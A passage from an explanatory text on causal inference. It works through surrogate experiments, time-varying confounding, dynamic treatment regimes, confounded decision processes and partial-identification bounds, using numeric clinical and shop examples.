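Nobody can set a person's cholesterol level directly, but researchers can assign a diet. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments*, use this case to ask when an experiment on one variable gives the effect of another. Let Z be diet, X cholesterol and Y heart disease:

Z → X → Y, X ↔ Z ↔ Y

The sets {Z, X, Y} and {Y} form a hedge, so the records do not determine the effect of cholesterol on heart disease.

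Suppose inactivity is the hidden cause behind X ↔ Z and stress is the one behind Z ↔ Y. Half the population is inactive and, independently, half is stressed. People eat a fatty diet if they are inactive or stressed, and a lean diet otherwise. The chance of high cholesterol is 20%, plus 20 points for people on a fatty diet and 40 points for the inactive. The chance of heart disease is 10%, plus 10 points for people with high cholesterol and 40 points for the stressed. If everyone had high cholesterol, 40% would develop heart disease, and if nobody had it, 30% would.

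The table compares the records of 4,000 people with a trial that assigns diets to 4,000 others by tossing a coin:

| Diet | Cholesterol | Records: people | Records: heart disease | Trial: people | Trial: heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatty | High | 2,000 | 880 (44%) | 1,200 | 480 (40%) |
| Fatty | Normal | 1,000 | 420 (42%) | 800 | 240 (30%) |
| Lean | High | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 320 (40%) |
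| Lean | Normal | 800 | 80 (10%) | 1,200 | 360 (30%) |

Across all the records, 41.8% of people with high cholesterol have heart disease, compared with 27.8% of the others, a difference of 14 points. Adjusting for diet gives 38% and 34%, a difference of only 4 points. The adjustment fails because diet is a collider. Active people who eat a fatty diet must be stressed, so among people on that diet, those with normal cholesterol are more often stressed than those with high cholesterol.

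In the trial, assigning diet by coin flip removes both hidden influences on it. Comparing people with high and normal cholesterol in either arm then gives the correct 40% and 30%. One arm would be enough in principle, but a second provides a check, because both should give the same percentages if the diagram is correct.

Pearl's do-calculus leads to the same formula. Rule 1 adds or drops an observation, rule 2 exchanges an action for an observation, and rule 3 adds or drops an action. Each rule applies when a d-separation condition holds after certain arrows are erased from the diagram. Here rule 3 turns P(y | do(x)) into P(y | do(x), do(z)), because diet cannot influence heart disease once cholesterol is fixed. Rule 2 then gives P(y | x, do(z)), because no hidden cause links cholesterol to heart disease once diet is fixed. Huang and Valtorta proved that these rules and ordinary probability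 are enough to derive every effect that is identifiable from records alone. Bareinboim and Pearl proved the same for records combined with experiments on surrogate variables, a problem they call z-identification.

They also give the exact condition. If the records alone do not identify the effect of X on Y, experiments on a set of surrogate variables do so only if some of those variables, Z, meet two requirements:

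- Z influences Y only through X.
- The effect of X on Y is identifiable in the diagram without the edges that point into Z.

If fat also damaged the heart by a route other than cholesterol, a trial that randomised diet would measure the effect of cholesterol among people who all eat the assigned diet, which is not how the population eats. If a gene influenced both cholesterol (X) and heart disease (Y), randomising diet would not remove that confounding, and the graph would still contain both X → Y and X ↔ Y.

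That last problem is common. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) describes encouragement designs in economics, such as a study that randomly offers employees financial rewards for learning about a retirement plan. People who are keen to save may both learn more about the plan and save more. If so, the hedge remains, and the economist needs a further assumption, like the one about equal effects in the coupon example.

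### Combining several experiments

Sometimes researchers have several experiments, none of which answers the question. Suppose kidney function influences both the choice of drug and blood pressure, while frailty influences both the choice of drug and recovery. If the records omit both:

X → M → Y, X ↔ M, X ↔ Y

The front-door formula fails because a hidden cause affects both who takes the drug and their blood pressure (X ↔ M). But two trials together give the drug's effect on recovery. A short trial assigned the drug at random and measured only blood pressure, which fell in 90% of patients on the drug and 10% of the others. Another trial lowered blood pressure by other means, and 50% of patients whose pressure was lowered recovered, compared with 30% of the others. Weighting the second trial's recovery rates by the first trial's percentages gives a recovery rate of 48% with the drug and 32%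 without it, the same as in the front-door example.

This is an example of g-identification, which means identifying an effect from a collection of c-factors, each from records or an experiment. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2023) states the rule established in *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem*. The analyst breaks the effect into c-factors as before, here Q[M] and Q[Y]. Each factor must be identifiable from a single source that covers all its variables, though different factors can come from different sources.

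To see why, suppose a hidden cause also links blood pressure to recovery. The drug lowers blood pressure in half of patients, and nobody's falls without it. Lowering blood pressure by other means cures half of patients, and nobody recovers unless their blood pressure falls. If the same half responds in both trials, the drug cures 50%. If the two halves don't overlap, it cures nobody. The calculation above would give 25%, which is right only if the two responses are independent.

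*Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability* (2018) studies trials that, like the short drug trial, measure only some of the variables. Nobody has found a complete method for arbitrary collections of such trials and records. In 2026, Kivva and colleagues showed by example that the do-calculus can miss identifiable effects. Their diagram is W ← X ↔ Z → T, and three files record X with Z, X with T, and Z with W. The analyst wants the joint distribution of W and T, which the three files together determine although no single file contains it.

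In one family of models, where every variable is a fair coin, the correlation between W and T is the X–T correlation times the Z–W correlation, divided by the X–Z correlation. For example, correlations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.05. If X and Z are uncorrelated, W and T must be too, but the formula gives 0/0. Kivva and colleagues prove that no single formula using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division works for every model. The do-calculus can only produce formulas of that kind, so it cannot produce one that works for every model.

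Learning how a whole system responds to every possible action can take many experiments. *Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions* (2018) proves a lower bound for diagrams with n yes-or-no variables, at most d arrows into each and at most ℓ variables in a c-component. Some of these diagrams need a number of experiments at least proportional to 2^(ℓd−2) × log n, even if researchers choose each experiment based on earlier results. With d = 2, raising ℓ from two to five multiplies this bound by 64.

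### Identifiable effects that are hard to estimate

Analysts have to estimate even an identifiable effect from a sample, and some formulas need an enormous one.

Even when no causes are hidden, the effects of rare treatments are hard to estimate from records. Estimating a recovery rate to within one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 patients on the treatment. If 1% of patients receive it, that means about a million records.

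Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Sampling of Atomic Interventions from Observations*, extend this reasoning to diagrams with hidden causes that meet Tian and Pearl's criterion. Let k be the size of the largest c-component. Let α be a lower limit on how often each combination of values occurs among the variables in X's c-component and their parents. To estimate the distribution of all n variables under do(x) to within ε, their algorithm needs a number of yes-or-no records that grows as:

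2^(2kd) × n / (α^k × ε²)

Doubling the number of variables doubles the number of records required, and halving ε quadruples it. The size of the c-components matters far more. With d = 2 and α = 0.01, going from k = 1 to k = 3 multiplies the figure by 2.56 million. The figure covers the worst case, so a particular problem may need far fewer records. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also prove that in some cases any method needs a number of records at least proportional to n × 2^d / (α × ε²). They leave open how much of the gap between the two figures a better algorithm could close.

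Some formulas amplify small errors in the records even when every combination of values occurs. Schulman and Srivastava (2016), in *Stability of Causal Inference*, construct identifiable effects for which a small relative error in the recorded probabilities can grow by a factor of order exp(n^0.49), where n is the number of variables. Ignoring constants, that is about 14,000 for 100 variables. They chose their causal diagrams to be difficult, and according to an abstract in Caltech's *CMI Seminar*, the problem does not arise for effects that some older, incomplete algorithms can identify. *Stability of Linear Structural Equation Models of Causal Inference* (2019) gives examples of linear models in which the amplification is arbitrarily large, whichever algorithm the analyst uses.

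*Two Layers of Instability in Causal Estimation* (Bellot, 2026) gives a measure of instability for effects that meet Tian and Pearl's criterion. Tian and Pearl's formula multiplies the probability of each record by the ratio Σ_x′ Q[S_X] / Q[S_X], and the largest such ratio indicates how far a small change in the distribution can move the answer. In the original front-door example, nine patients took the drug and recovered although their blood pressure did not fall. The formula counts each of them 0.30/0.09, or about 3.3, times. Simply comparing patients by treatment would count everyone on the drug twice, because half the patients took it.

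Analysts can reduce one source of error with a doubly robust estimator, which combines regression with weighting. It predicts each patient's outcome, then corrects the total using the weighted prediction errors of the patients who received the treatment. The estimate is right if either the regression or the propensity model is right.

The first section's less rigid doctor gave treatment 0 to 80 of the 800 patients aged below 0.8, and 40 of them recovered. If the analyst's regression predicts a recovery rate of 30% instead of the true 50%, it predicts 24 recoveries among those 80 and 240 if all 800 had received treatment 0. Dividing the 16 recoveries beyond the predicted 24 by the propensity of 0.1 adds 160, which brings the total to the correct 400. If the regression is right but the analyst uses a propensity of 0.2, the correction is zero and the total is still 400. If both are wrong, the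 total is 320. The 2020 paper on semiparametric inference named in the previous section builds estimators for many diagrams with hidden variables that are likewise correct when either the regression or the propensity is right.

Bellot shows that such estimates can still change abruptly when overlap is poor. Weighting, regression and doubly robust methods each in effect select one model that fits the records and estimate the effect under it. If two models fit almost equally well, a tiny change in the data can change which one is selected. The mean or median effect across all plausible models, weighted by their fit and the analyst's prior beliefs, changes gradually but depends on those beliefs.

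## What changes when decisions follow one another?

Doctors treating a chronic disease make a series of decisions, and each one changes the situation in which they make the next. The first treatment alters a symptom, which then influences the choice of the second treatment. If the symptom is also a sign of a hidden cause of the outcome, an analyst who ignores it will misestimate the treatments' effects, and so will one who adjusts for it in the usual way. Statisticians call this problem time-varying confounding.

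### A fever between two drugs

Suppose 2,000 patients have an infection, and a coin flip determines who gets a first drug (X₁). A week later doctors check each patient for fever (S) and decide whether to add a second drug (X₂). After a month they record whether each patient has recovered (Y). Half the infections are severe, but nobody records which.

- Without the first drug, 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild cases have a fever after a week. With it, 40% of severe cases and no mild cases do.
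- Doctors give the second drug to 80% of patients with a fever and 20% of those without.
- The chance of recovery is 20%, plus 40 points if the infection is mild, 5 points for the first drug and 10 points for the second.

Severity influences both fever and recovery, but it influences the choice of second drug only through the fever:

X₁ → S → X₂, X₁ → Y, X₂ → Y, S ↔ Y

The file would contain these records:

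| First drug | Fever | Second drug | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 400 | 152 | 38% |
| No | Yes | No | 100 | 28 | 28% |
| No | No | Yes | 100 | 62 | 62% |
| No | No | No | 400 | 208 | 52% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 160 | 56 | 35% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 160 | 96 | 60% |
| Yes | No | No | 640 | 320 | 50% |

If an analyst ignores fever, the second drug seems to do harm. Among patients who did not take the first drug, 42.8% of those on the second drug recovered, compared with 47.2% of those who did not take it. Doctors mostly gave the second drug to patients with a fever, who more often had severe infections.

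Splitting the file by fever corrects this comparison, and the second drug now adds 10 points in every group. But the first drug seems to do harm. Among patients who took the second drug, those with a fever recover 35% of the time with the first drug and 38% without it, and those without a fever recover 60% of the time with it and 62% without it. This happens because the first drug cures the fever of half the severe cases that would have had one, which moves them into the group without fever. That group then contains more severe cases, and the patients who still have a fever are all severe. Both groups therefore do worse on average, although the drug harmed nobody. In the diagram, fever is a collider on the path X₁ → S ↔ Y, and splitting by fever opens that path.

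The next table compares both methods with the true rates. The adjusted column averages the two fever groups, weighted by their shares of all patients (35% and 65%).

| Plan for everyone | Ignoring fever | Adjusting for fever | True recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither drug | 47.2% | 43.6% | 40% |
| First drug only | 48.5% | 41.3% | 45% |
| Second drug only | 42.8% | 53.6% | 50% |
| Both drugs | 47.5% | 51.3% | 55% |

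The best plan is to give both drugs, but an analyst who ignores fever would choose the first alone, and one who adjusts for it would choose the second alone.

The adjustment went wrong in its weights. It used the share of patients with a fever in the whole file, but that share depends on the first drug: it is 50% without the drug and 20% with it. The correct formula weights the groups by the fever rate that each choice of first drug produces:

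P(y | do(x₁, x₂)) = Σ_s P(s | x₁) P(y | x₁, s, x₂)

For both drugs this gives 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 60% = 55%, and for neither it gives 0.5 × 28% + 0.5 × 52% = 40%. The epidemiologist James Robins introduced this calculation, which statisticians call the g-formula. The same formula can be derived from c-components. Fever and recovery form one component, with c-factor P(s | x₁) P(y | x₁, s, x₂). Summing that factor over s gives the distribution of Y.

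Inverse-probability weighting gives the same result if the analyst divides by the probability of each decision in turn. Patients on both drugs had a 0.5 probability of getting the first, and then a 0.8 probability of getting the second if they had a fever or 0.2 if they did not. Each of the 56 recoveries among patients with a fever therefore counts 2.5 times, and each of the 96 among patients without one counts 10 times. The total is 1,100 recoveries per 2,000 patients, or 55%.

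Comparing patients by the first drug alone is also valid here, because a coin flip decided who got it. This comparison measures the effect of the first drug if doctors keep choosing who gets the second drug as they did before. Of the patients who took the first drug, 48.2% recovered, against 45% of the others. The gap is 3.2 points rather than 5 because doctors gave the second drug less often to patients whose fever had gone.

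### Rules that respond to the patient

Doctors rarely fix a whole sequence of treatments in advance. A dynamic treatment regime is a sequence of decision rules, one per stage, each using the patient's history so far. To evaluate one, the analyst multiplies each term of the g-formula by the probability that the rules would choose those treatments:

E[Y | do(π)] = Σ P(s | x₁) E[Y | x₁, s, x₂] π₁(x₁) π₂(x₂ | x₁, s)

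The sum runs over x₁, s and x₂, and π₁ and π₂ are the rules for the two stages.

Suppose the second drug still raises recovery by 10 points in patients with a fever, but has a side effect that lowers it by 10 points in patients without one. This adds an arrow S → Y to the diagram, but the formula stays the same because S and Y were already in the same component. The best fixed plan is now the first drug alone, which cures 45%. Giving the first drug to everyone and the second only to patients with a fever cures 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 50% = 47%.

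Analysts can find the best regime by working backwards. They first find the better second treatment for each possible history. Here that means giving the second drug to patients with a fever. The resulting recovery rates are 38% and 52% without the first drug and 35% and 50% with it. Analysts then treat those rates as the outcome of the first decision. Starting without the first drug gives 0.5 × 38% + 0.5 × 52% = 45%, so starting with it is better, at 47%. Analysts work backwards because the value of a first treatment depends on how well the doctors respond to its results.

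With many stages and many symptoms, analysts replace each table of rates with a regression. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2025) describes a problem with this. Even if a straight-line model fits the last stage exactly, it generally does not fit the stage before. The outcome for that earlier stage is the better of two predicted values, and this maximum bends where the preferred treatment changes. A linear regression for the earlier stage can therefore recommend the wrong treatment even when there are no hidden confounders.

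Wang and Tom list four conditions for learning the best regime from records:

- The recorded outcome is the one that the patient would have had under the treatments actually received.
- One patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome, a condition that vaccination against an infectious disease can violate.
- Overlap holds at every stage, for every history that occurs.
- Given the recorded history, the choice of treatment at each stage is independent of what would happen to the patient under any sequence of treatments.

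Hidden confounders violate the last condition, which reinforcement learning also needs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that calling a method "off-policy" does not provide any of the assumptions linking the decision rule that produced the data to the rule being evaluated.

The history in these conditions may have to include more than the latest state. In an example by Bareinboim and colleagues, the first state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is 1 if the second action differs from that state. A rule based only on the current state produces this outcome half the time, while one that uses the first state always produces it.

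### What a shop's records hide

In the fever example, no hidden cause influenced a drug directly. In the confounded Markov decision process of the shop, whose diagram appeared earlier, unrecorded mistakes influence the manager's decision as well as its results. Bareinboim and colleagues attach numbers to this example. S is 1 when the stock is full, X is 1 when the manager buys, Y is 1 when the shop makes a profit, and S′ is the next day's stock:

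X = S ⊕ U₁

Y = S ⊕ X ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₃

S′ = (S or X) ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₂

As before, a ⊕ b is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1. U₁ stands for operating errors, U₂ for changes in demand and U₃ for changes in prices. All three are drawn afresh each day. U₁ is 1 with probability 0.9, and U₂ and U₃ are each 1 with probability 0.1.

The numbers are unrealistic, but they make the confounding easy to follow. Buying pays on a day with an error only if the stock is full, and on a day without one only if the stock is empty. The manager always does the wrong thing, so S ⊕ X ⊕ U₁ is 0 every day and the shop makes a profit only when prices change, on 10% of days. If a reward tomorrow counts 0.9 times as much as one today, a steady reward of 0.1 a day is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 in total.

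Now suppose a program takes over and buys exactly when the stock is full. It knows nothing about the errors, but it no longer reacts to them. Its reward is U₁ ⊕ U₃, which is 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the total is 8.2. The table shows how far the records are from the effects of acting:

| Stock today | Buy? | Profit in the records | Profit if the choice is set | Full tomorrow in the records | Full tomorrow if the choice is set |
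|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Empty | Yes | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Full | No | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Full | Yes | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

Reinforcement learning programs usually plan with the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is today's reward plus 0.9 times the value of the best action tomorrow. With the true effects, buying on an empty stock is worth 0.18 + 0.9 × 8.2 = 7.56, and not buying is worth 8.2. With the recorded profits, every action is worth 1 in every state, so all policies tie. (The paper gives this value as 9, but a discounted reward of 0.1 a day adds up to 1.) Bareinboim and colleagues take one of the tied policies, buying only when the stock is empty, which would earn 0.18 a day, or 1.8 in total.

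The recorded transition probabilities, which describe moves from one state to the next, are misleading too. Suppose the owner only wants the stock to be full as often as possible. In the records, when the manager buys, a full stock stays full with probability 0.9 and an empty one fills with probability 0.1. A model built from the recorded probabilities predicts that, in the long run, always buying will keep the stock full on 50% of days and never buying will do so on 10%. In fact, always buying keeps it full on 18% of days and never buying on 50%. The model ranks the two policies in the wrong order because the manager bought with a full stock only on days without an error, when a full stock stays full.

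As the earlier diagram showed, the records still look like those of an ordinary Markov decision process. The data also look this way when a program chooses the actions. The shop therefore has two ordinary decision processes with different probabilities, and we cannot tell from the data that the recorded one is the wrong one to plan with.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for every process with this diagram, there is another with the same recorded transitions and average rewards but different effects of acting. For the shop, one such process keeps the manager's equation, sets Y = U₃, and sets tomorrow's stock to (S and X) ⊕ U₂. It produces the same file, but every policy earns 0.1 a day. The next section uses a worst-case version of the Bellman equation to derive the range of values consistent with such a file.

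### The sequential backdoor condition

The effect of a sequence of actions can sometimes be estimated even when a hidden cause influences one of them. Pearl and Robins gave a graphical test for such sequences in 1995. For each action Xᵢ, the analyst erases the arrows out of Xᵢ and all edges into later actions. In the resulting graph, Xᵢ must be independent of the outcome given the earlier actions and the states recorded before Xᵢ. If every action passes, the g-formula and weighting both give the effect of setting the whole sequence.

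The test erases the edges into later actions because the plan will set those actions from outside. In the fever example, X₁ has no backdoor path because a coin assigned it. The second drug has the backdoor path X₂ ← S ↔ Y, and conditioning on S blocks it. The test allows the analyst to adjust for fever when estimating the second drug's effect, even though the first drug influences fever. The ordinary backdoor criterion, applied to both drugs at once, does not allow this.

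Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which hidden causes influence both actions and the test still succeeds:

S₁ = U₁, X₁ = U₁ ⊕ U₄, S₂ = S₁ ⊕ X₁ ⊕ U₂, X₂ = U₂ ⊕ U₅, Y = S₁ ⊕ X₂ ⊕ U₃

(The paper prints X₁ in the equation for Y, but its table of probabilities requires X₂.) U₁, U₂ and U₃ each equal 1 with probability 0.1, and U₄ and U₅ each equal 1 with probability 0.5. The assumption of no unmeasured confounders fails because U₁ influences both X₁ and S₁, and U₂ influences both X₂ and S₂. But U₁ affects the outcome only through S₁, which is in the data, and U₂ affects it only through X₂.

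One policy sets X₁ equal to S₁ and X₂ to the opposite of S₁. Under it, Y is 1 unless U₃ is 1, so the expected reward is 0.9. In 10,000 records, 2,250 have S₁ = 0 and actions that match the policy, and 2,025 of these have Y = 1. Another 250 have S₁ = 1 and matching actions, and 225 of these have Y = 1. Each of the two actions had a probability of one half, so each matching record counts four times, and the estimated reward is 4 × (2,025 + 225) / 10,000 = 0.9.

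The fair coins make this case easier by leaving the actions statistically unrelated to U₁ and U₂, but the method works without them. If U₄ and U₅ were each 1 with probability 0.2, the policy's choice of X₁ would have a propensity of 0.8, and its choice of X₂ would have a propensity of 0.26 when S₁ = 0 and 0.74 when S₁ = 1. Weighting by these propensities would still give 0.9.

The 1995 condition covers sequences of actions fixed in advance. For policies that respond to states, Bareinboim and colleagues have the analyst erase the arrows into later actions, then add arrows into those actions from the states the policy uses. The added arrows can open a path, so the condition is harder to satisfy.

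For example, suppose the imaginary clinic from the first section sees its patients again after the first treatment, and doctors may give those still ill a second treatment. Whether a patient relapses a year later depends only on the second treatment, which raises the share who avoid a relapse from 20% to 50%. The analyst can then evaluate any fixed sequence of treatments, because once the sequence is fixed, the hidden effect of age on the first treatment and on early recovery cannot influence relapse.

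But the policy "give everyone treatment 0, then treat those who are still ill" creates such a route. Its success depends on how many patients are still ill after treatment 0, which is 60%, 100% or 70% in the three models that fit the clinic's file. The policy would therefore succeed in 38%, 50% or 41% of cases, respectively, and the file does not determine which. Wang and Tom likewise require only a weaker version of their independence condition for fixed sequences, but for dynamic regimes they also require independence from the intermediate outcomes.

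### Tian's method for plans

When the sequential backdoor condition fails, c-components may still give an answer. The method, due to Jin Tian, reduces a policy to the fixed actions that it might choose:

P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(y, s | do(x)) × π₁(x₁ | s₁) × π₂(x₂ | s₂) × …

Here s stands for the states that influence the outcome under the policy and x for the actions that do, and the sum runs over both. The policy's own probabilities are known, so the hidden causes matter only for the effect of fixed actions on the outcome and states together. The analyst proceeds as follows:

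1. Redraw the diagram with the policy's arrows into each action, and keep only the outcome and its ancestors.
2. Delete the actions and split the remaining variables into c-components.
3. Extract the c-factor of each component from the records, using the algorithm described earlier.
4. Multiply the factors together, then by the policy's probabilities, and sum.

Bareinboim and colleagues note that the effect of the policy is identifiable if and only if the joint effect of the fixed actions is.

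The front-door example shows what the method adds. A drug (X₁) lowered blood pressure (S), which helped recovery (Y), and frailty influenced both the choice of drug and recovery. Suppose doctors may now add a second drug (X₂) after checking blood pressure. It raises the recovery rate by 10 points in patients whose pressure did not fall, and frailty has no influence on who gets it:

X₁ → S → X₂ → Y, S → Y, X₁ ↔ Y

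The sequential backdoor condition fails at once, because X₁ ↔ Y is open and no earlier state exists to block it. After the actions are deleted, S and Y are separate components. Q[S] is P(s | x₁). To get Q[Y], the analyst starts from Q[X₁, Y] = P(x₁) P(y | x₁, s, x₂) and sums over x₁, which is not an ancestor of Y within that pair. The effect of a policy π₂ after setting the first drug to x₁ is therefore:

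Σ_s P(s | x₁) Σ_x₂ π₂(x₂ | s) Σ_x₁′ P(x₁′) P(y | x₁′, s, x₂)

Half the patients in the file took the first drug, so both weights in the last sum are 0.5. If blood pressure falls and doctors give no second drug, the sum is 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.50. If it does not fall and they give the second drug, the sum is 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.40. Giving everyone the first drug, and adding the second if blood pressure does not fall, therefore cures 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 49%. Skipping the first drug and giving the second only if blood pressure does not fall cures 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 41%.

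The method fails for the shop on the first day, because buying and profit form the same hedge as treatment and recovery in the clinic.

### Fresh and persistent hidden causes

Each day's error in the shop is independent of every other day's, so each c-component contains only one day's decision and profit and the next day's stock, however long the records run. A persistent hidden cause, such as one careless employee or a patient's lifelong frailty, joins every day's variables into a single component. The alcohol treatment example in Bareinboim and colleagues has such a cause. Doctors first choose between behavioural therapy and medication, then decide two months later whether to intensify treatment. In one version of the model, the same hidden variable influences both decisions and the patient's abstinence over the following year.

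When the hidden causes are drawn anew each day, the same error recurs daily. In the shop, the recorded profit understates the good policy by 0.72 a day, which is 7.2 over ten days and 72 over a hundred. Errors in the transitions can grow faster. If each day's model puts up to δ of the probability on the wrong states, a mistake on day t can affect the reward on all the remaining T − t days. With daily rewards between 0 and 1, the total error can reach δ × T(T − 1)/2. For δ = 0.01 that is 0.45 over ten days, but 49.5 over a hundred. This is a worst case, in which the effect of a mistake never fades. In the shop, earlier stock levels soon stop affecting the current one, so the predicted number of full days under constant buying is wrong by about 32 in every hundred, however long the shop runs.

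To compare the two kinds of hidden cause directly, suppose a daily pill does nothing at all. Patients have a good day with probability 0.9 if they are strong and 0.5 if they are weak, and half are strong. Doctors can see who is strong and give the pill to 80% of strong patients and 20% of weak ones. The file omits strength. The true rate of good days is 70% with or without the pill. An analyst estimates the effect of taking it every day from the patients who did so:

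| Days | Strength changes at random each night | Strength lasts for life | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 70% |
| 2 | 82% | 87.6% | 70% |
| 3 | 82% | 89.4% | 70% |
| 10 | 82% | 90.0% | 70% |

If strength changes every night, the estimate is 12 points too high on any day, so it overstates the total by 1.2 good days in ten. If strength lasts for life, each further day on the pill is further evidence that the patient is strong. Among the matching patients, 94% are strong after two days and almost all after ten. The error levels off at 20 points, since no group does better than the strong patients. The total over ten days is then 2 good days too high.

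The comparison changes if the outcome is a long unbroken run of good days. If strength changes nightly, the true chance of ten good days in a row is 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8%, but the estimate is 0.82¹⁰ = 13.7%, nearly five times as high, and the ratio grows with the number of days. If strength is lifelong, the true chance is 17.5% and the estimate is 34.9%. In this case the estimate can never be more than twice the true chance, because half of all patients are strong and their chance equals the estimate.

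A persistent cause also affects the history, so the history can help the analyst infer it. On the first day, patients on the pill seem to do 24 points better than the others (82% against 58%). Among patients who had nine good days in the first ten and took the pill on five of the ten, the odds of being strong are about 40 to 1. On day 11, those who take the pill have a good day 89.7% of the time and those who don't 86.3%, so the spurious effect has shrunk to 3.4 points. But for patients with seven good days out of ten, a record that either type could easily produce, it is still 22 points. Adjusting for the whole history therefore reduces the bias on later days for some patients, but it does nothing for the first day, and it would not help at all if strength changed every night.

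A history that predicts the next outcome does not prove that a persistent confounder exists. In the fever example, the severity of the infection also lasted throughout, and a longer file would show signs of it. It caused no bias once the analyst used the g-formula, because it affected the doctors' choices only through the recorded fever. Bias depends on whether the hidden variable influenced the decisions by any unrecorded route.

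Randomising every decision removes the problem for both kinds of hidden cause, since chance then determines each action. Bareinboim and colleagues describe such trials, called sequential multiple assignment randomised trials, and show that analysts can use data collected under any known policy to evaluate others, as long as there is overlap. These trials need more patients with each added stage because, as with the sepsis records, fewer patients follow any one plan throughout.

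## What can be concluded when the effect cannot be pinned down?

Records that do not determine the exact effect of an action may still limit it to a range. Finding that range is called partial identification. For example, the clinic's records are consistent with treatment 0 curing 0%, 30% or 40% of patients, but not 90%.

### Bounds without assumptions

Of 1,000 patients in the clinic's file, 200 received treatment 0 and none of them recovered. The other 800 received treatment 1, and 300 of them recovered. Giving everyone treatment 0 would change nothing for the first 200, but anywhere from none to all of the other 800 might have recovered on it. The recovery rate under do(X=0) is therefore between 0 and 0.8. Under do(X=1), the 300 recoveries would still happen, and anywhere from none to all of the 200 patients who received treatment 0 might also recover, so the rate is between 0.3 and 0.5.

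The same reasoning works for any outcome that must lie between a lowest value a and a highest value b. Writing ¬x for "any action other than x":

P(x) E[Y | x] + P(¬x) a ≤ E[Y | do(x)] ≤ P(x) E[Y | x] + P(¬x) b

The economist Charles Manski derived these bounds, called the natural bounds, in 1990. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) explains them as a problem of missing data, since nobody observes what would have happened on the other treatment. For a yes-or-no outcome, the range has width P(¬x), the share of people who did not receive treatment x. Collecting more records does not reduce that share. If the outcome has no highest or lowest value, the bounds are infinitely wide.

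The true rates, 0.4 and 0.3, lie inside the clinic's two ranges. But the ranges overlap, so we can't tell from them which treatment has the higher rate. The rate under treatment 1 minus the rate under treatment 0 could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5.

The ranges for any two actions will overlap in any set of records, because the records always fit a model in which the treatment has no effect. In that model every action achieves the overall rate in the records, here 0.3, so each action's range must contain that rate. An analyst has to add an assumption or more data to rank the actions.

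### Tighter bounds from an instrument

An instrument is a recorded variable that influences which action people receive, influences the outcome only through that action, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. The discount coupons in an earlier example were an instrument, and in Manski's example the instrument is the clinician who treats the patient. Suppose the bounds on survival under some treatment are 0.4 to 0.7 from one clinician's records, 0.2 to 0.6 from another's and 0.5 to 1 from a third's. If the three see the same kinds of patients, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The lower limit comes from the third clinician's range, even though it is the widest.

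Random assignment is an instrument too, even when some people ignore it. In the clinic's coin-toss trial, the oldest fifth of patients insisted on treatment 0. Everyone assigned to treatment 0 took it, so its recovery rate is exactly 0.4. Of those assigned to treatment 1, 30% took it and recovered and 20% refused it, so the recovery rate if everyone took treatment 1 is between 0.3 and 0.5. The difference between the treatments is therefore between −0.1 and 0.1. This range is a fifth as wide as the earlier one.

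Balke and Pearl showed in the 1990s that intersecting ranges can waste information. Suppose chance decides which of two doctors a patient sees, and the records are:

| Per 100 patients | Treatment 0 | Recovered | Treatment 1 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 55 | 55 | 45 | 45 |
| Doctor B | 45 | 45 | 55 | 0 |

Intersecting the ranges gives a recovery rate of 0.55 to 1 for treatment 0 and exactly 0.45 for treatment 1. But the data also rule out any patient who would not recover on treatment 0. All of doctor A's patients recovered, so doctor A must give such a patient treatment 1, and the patient must recover on it. All of doctor B's patients on treatment 0 recovered too, so doctor B must also give such a patient treatment 1, but none of doctor B's patients recover on it. The same patient would have to both recover and not recover on treatment 1. Since chance sends the same mix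 of patients to both doctors, there are no such patients. Treatment 0 therefore cures everyone, and treatment 1 lowers the recovery rate by exactly 55 points.

Balke and Pearl's general method automates this reasoning. With a yes-or-no instrument, there are sixteen types of patient, because a patient can respond to the instrument in four ways (always take the treatment, never take it, follow the instrument or do the opposite) and to the treatment in four ways. *IV-ICL* (2026) describes how a linear programme finds the largest and smallest average effects among the mixtures of types that reproduce the records. The lower bound is the largest of eight expressions, and the upper bound is the smallest of eight others. *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables* (2026) gives the simpler case in which nobody does the opposite of what they are assigned, where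 each bound needs only four expressions. According to *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (2023), Balke and Pearl's bounds were substantially narrower in simulations than the earlier ones by Manski and by James Robins.

### The causal Bellman equation

Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, carry the natural bounds into sequences of decisions. They consider a confounded Markov decision process, such as the shop, in which the hidden causes are drawn afresh at every step. The lowest possible value of taking action x in state s, and following a policy π afterwards, is:

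Q(s, x) = P(x | s) × [R(s, x) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, x, s′) V(s′)] + P(¬x | s) × [a + γ min_s′ V(s′)]

V(s) = Σ_x π(x | s) Q(s, x)

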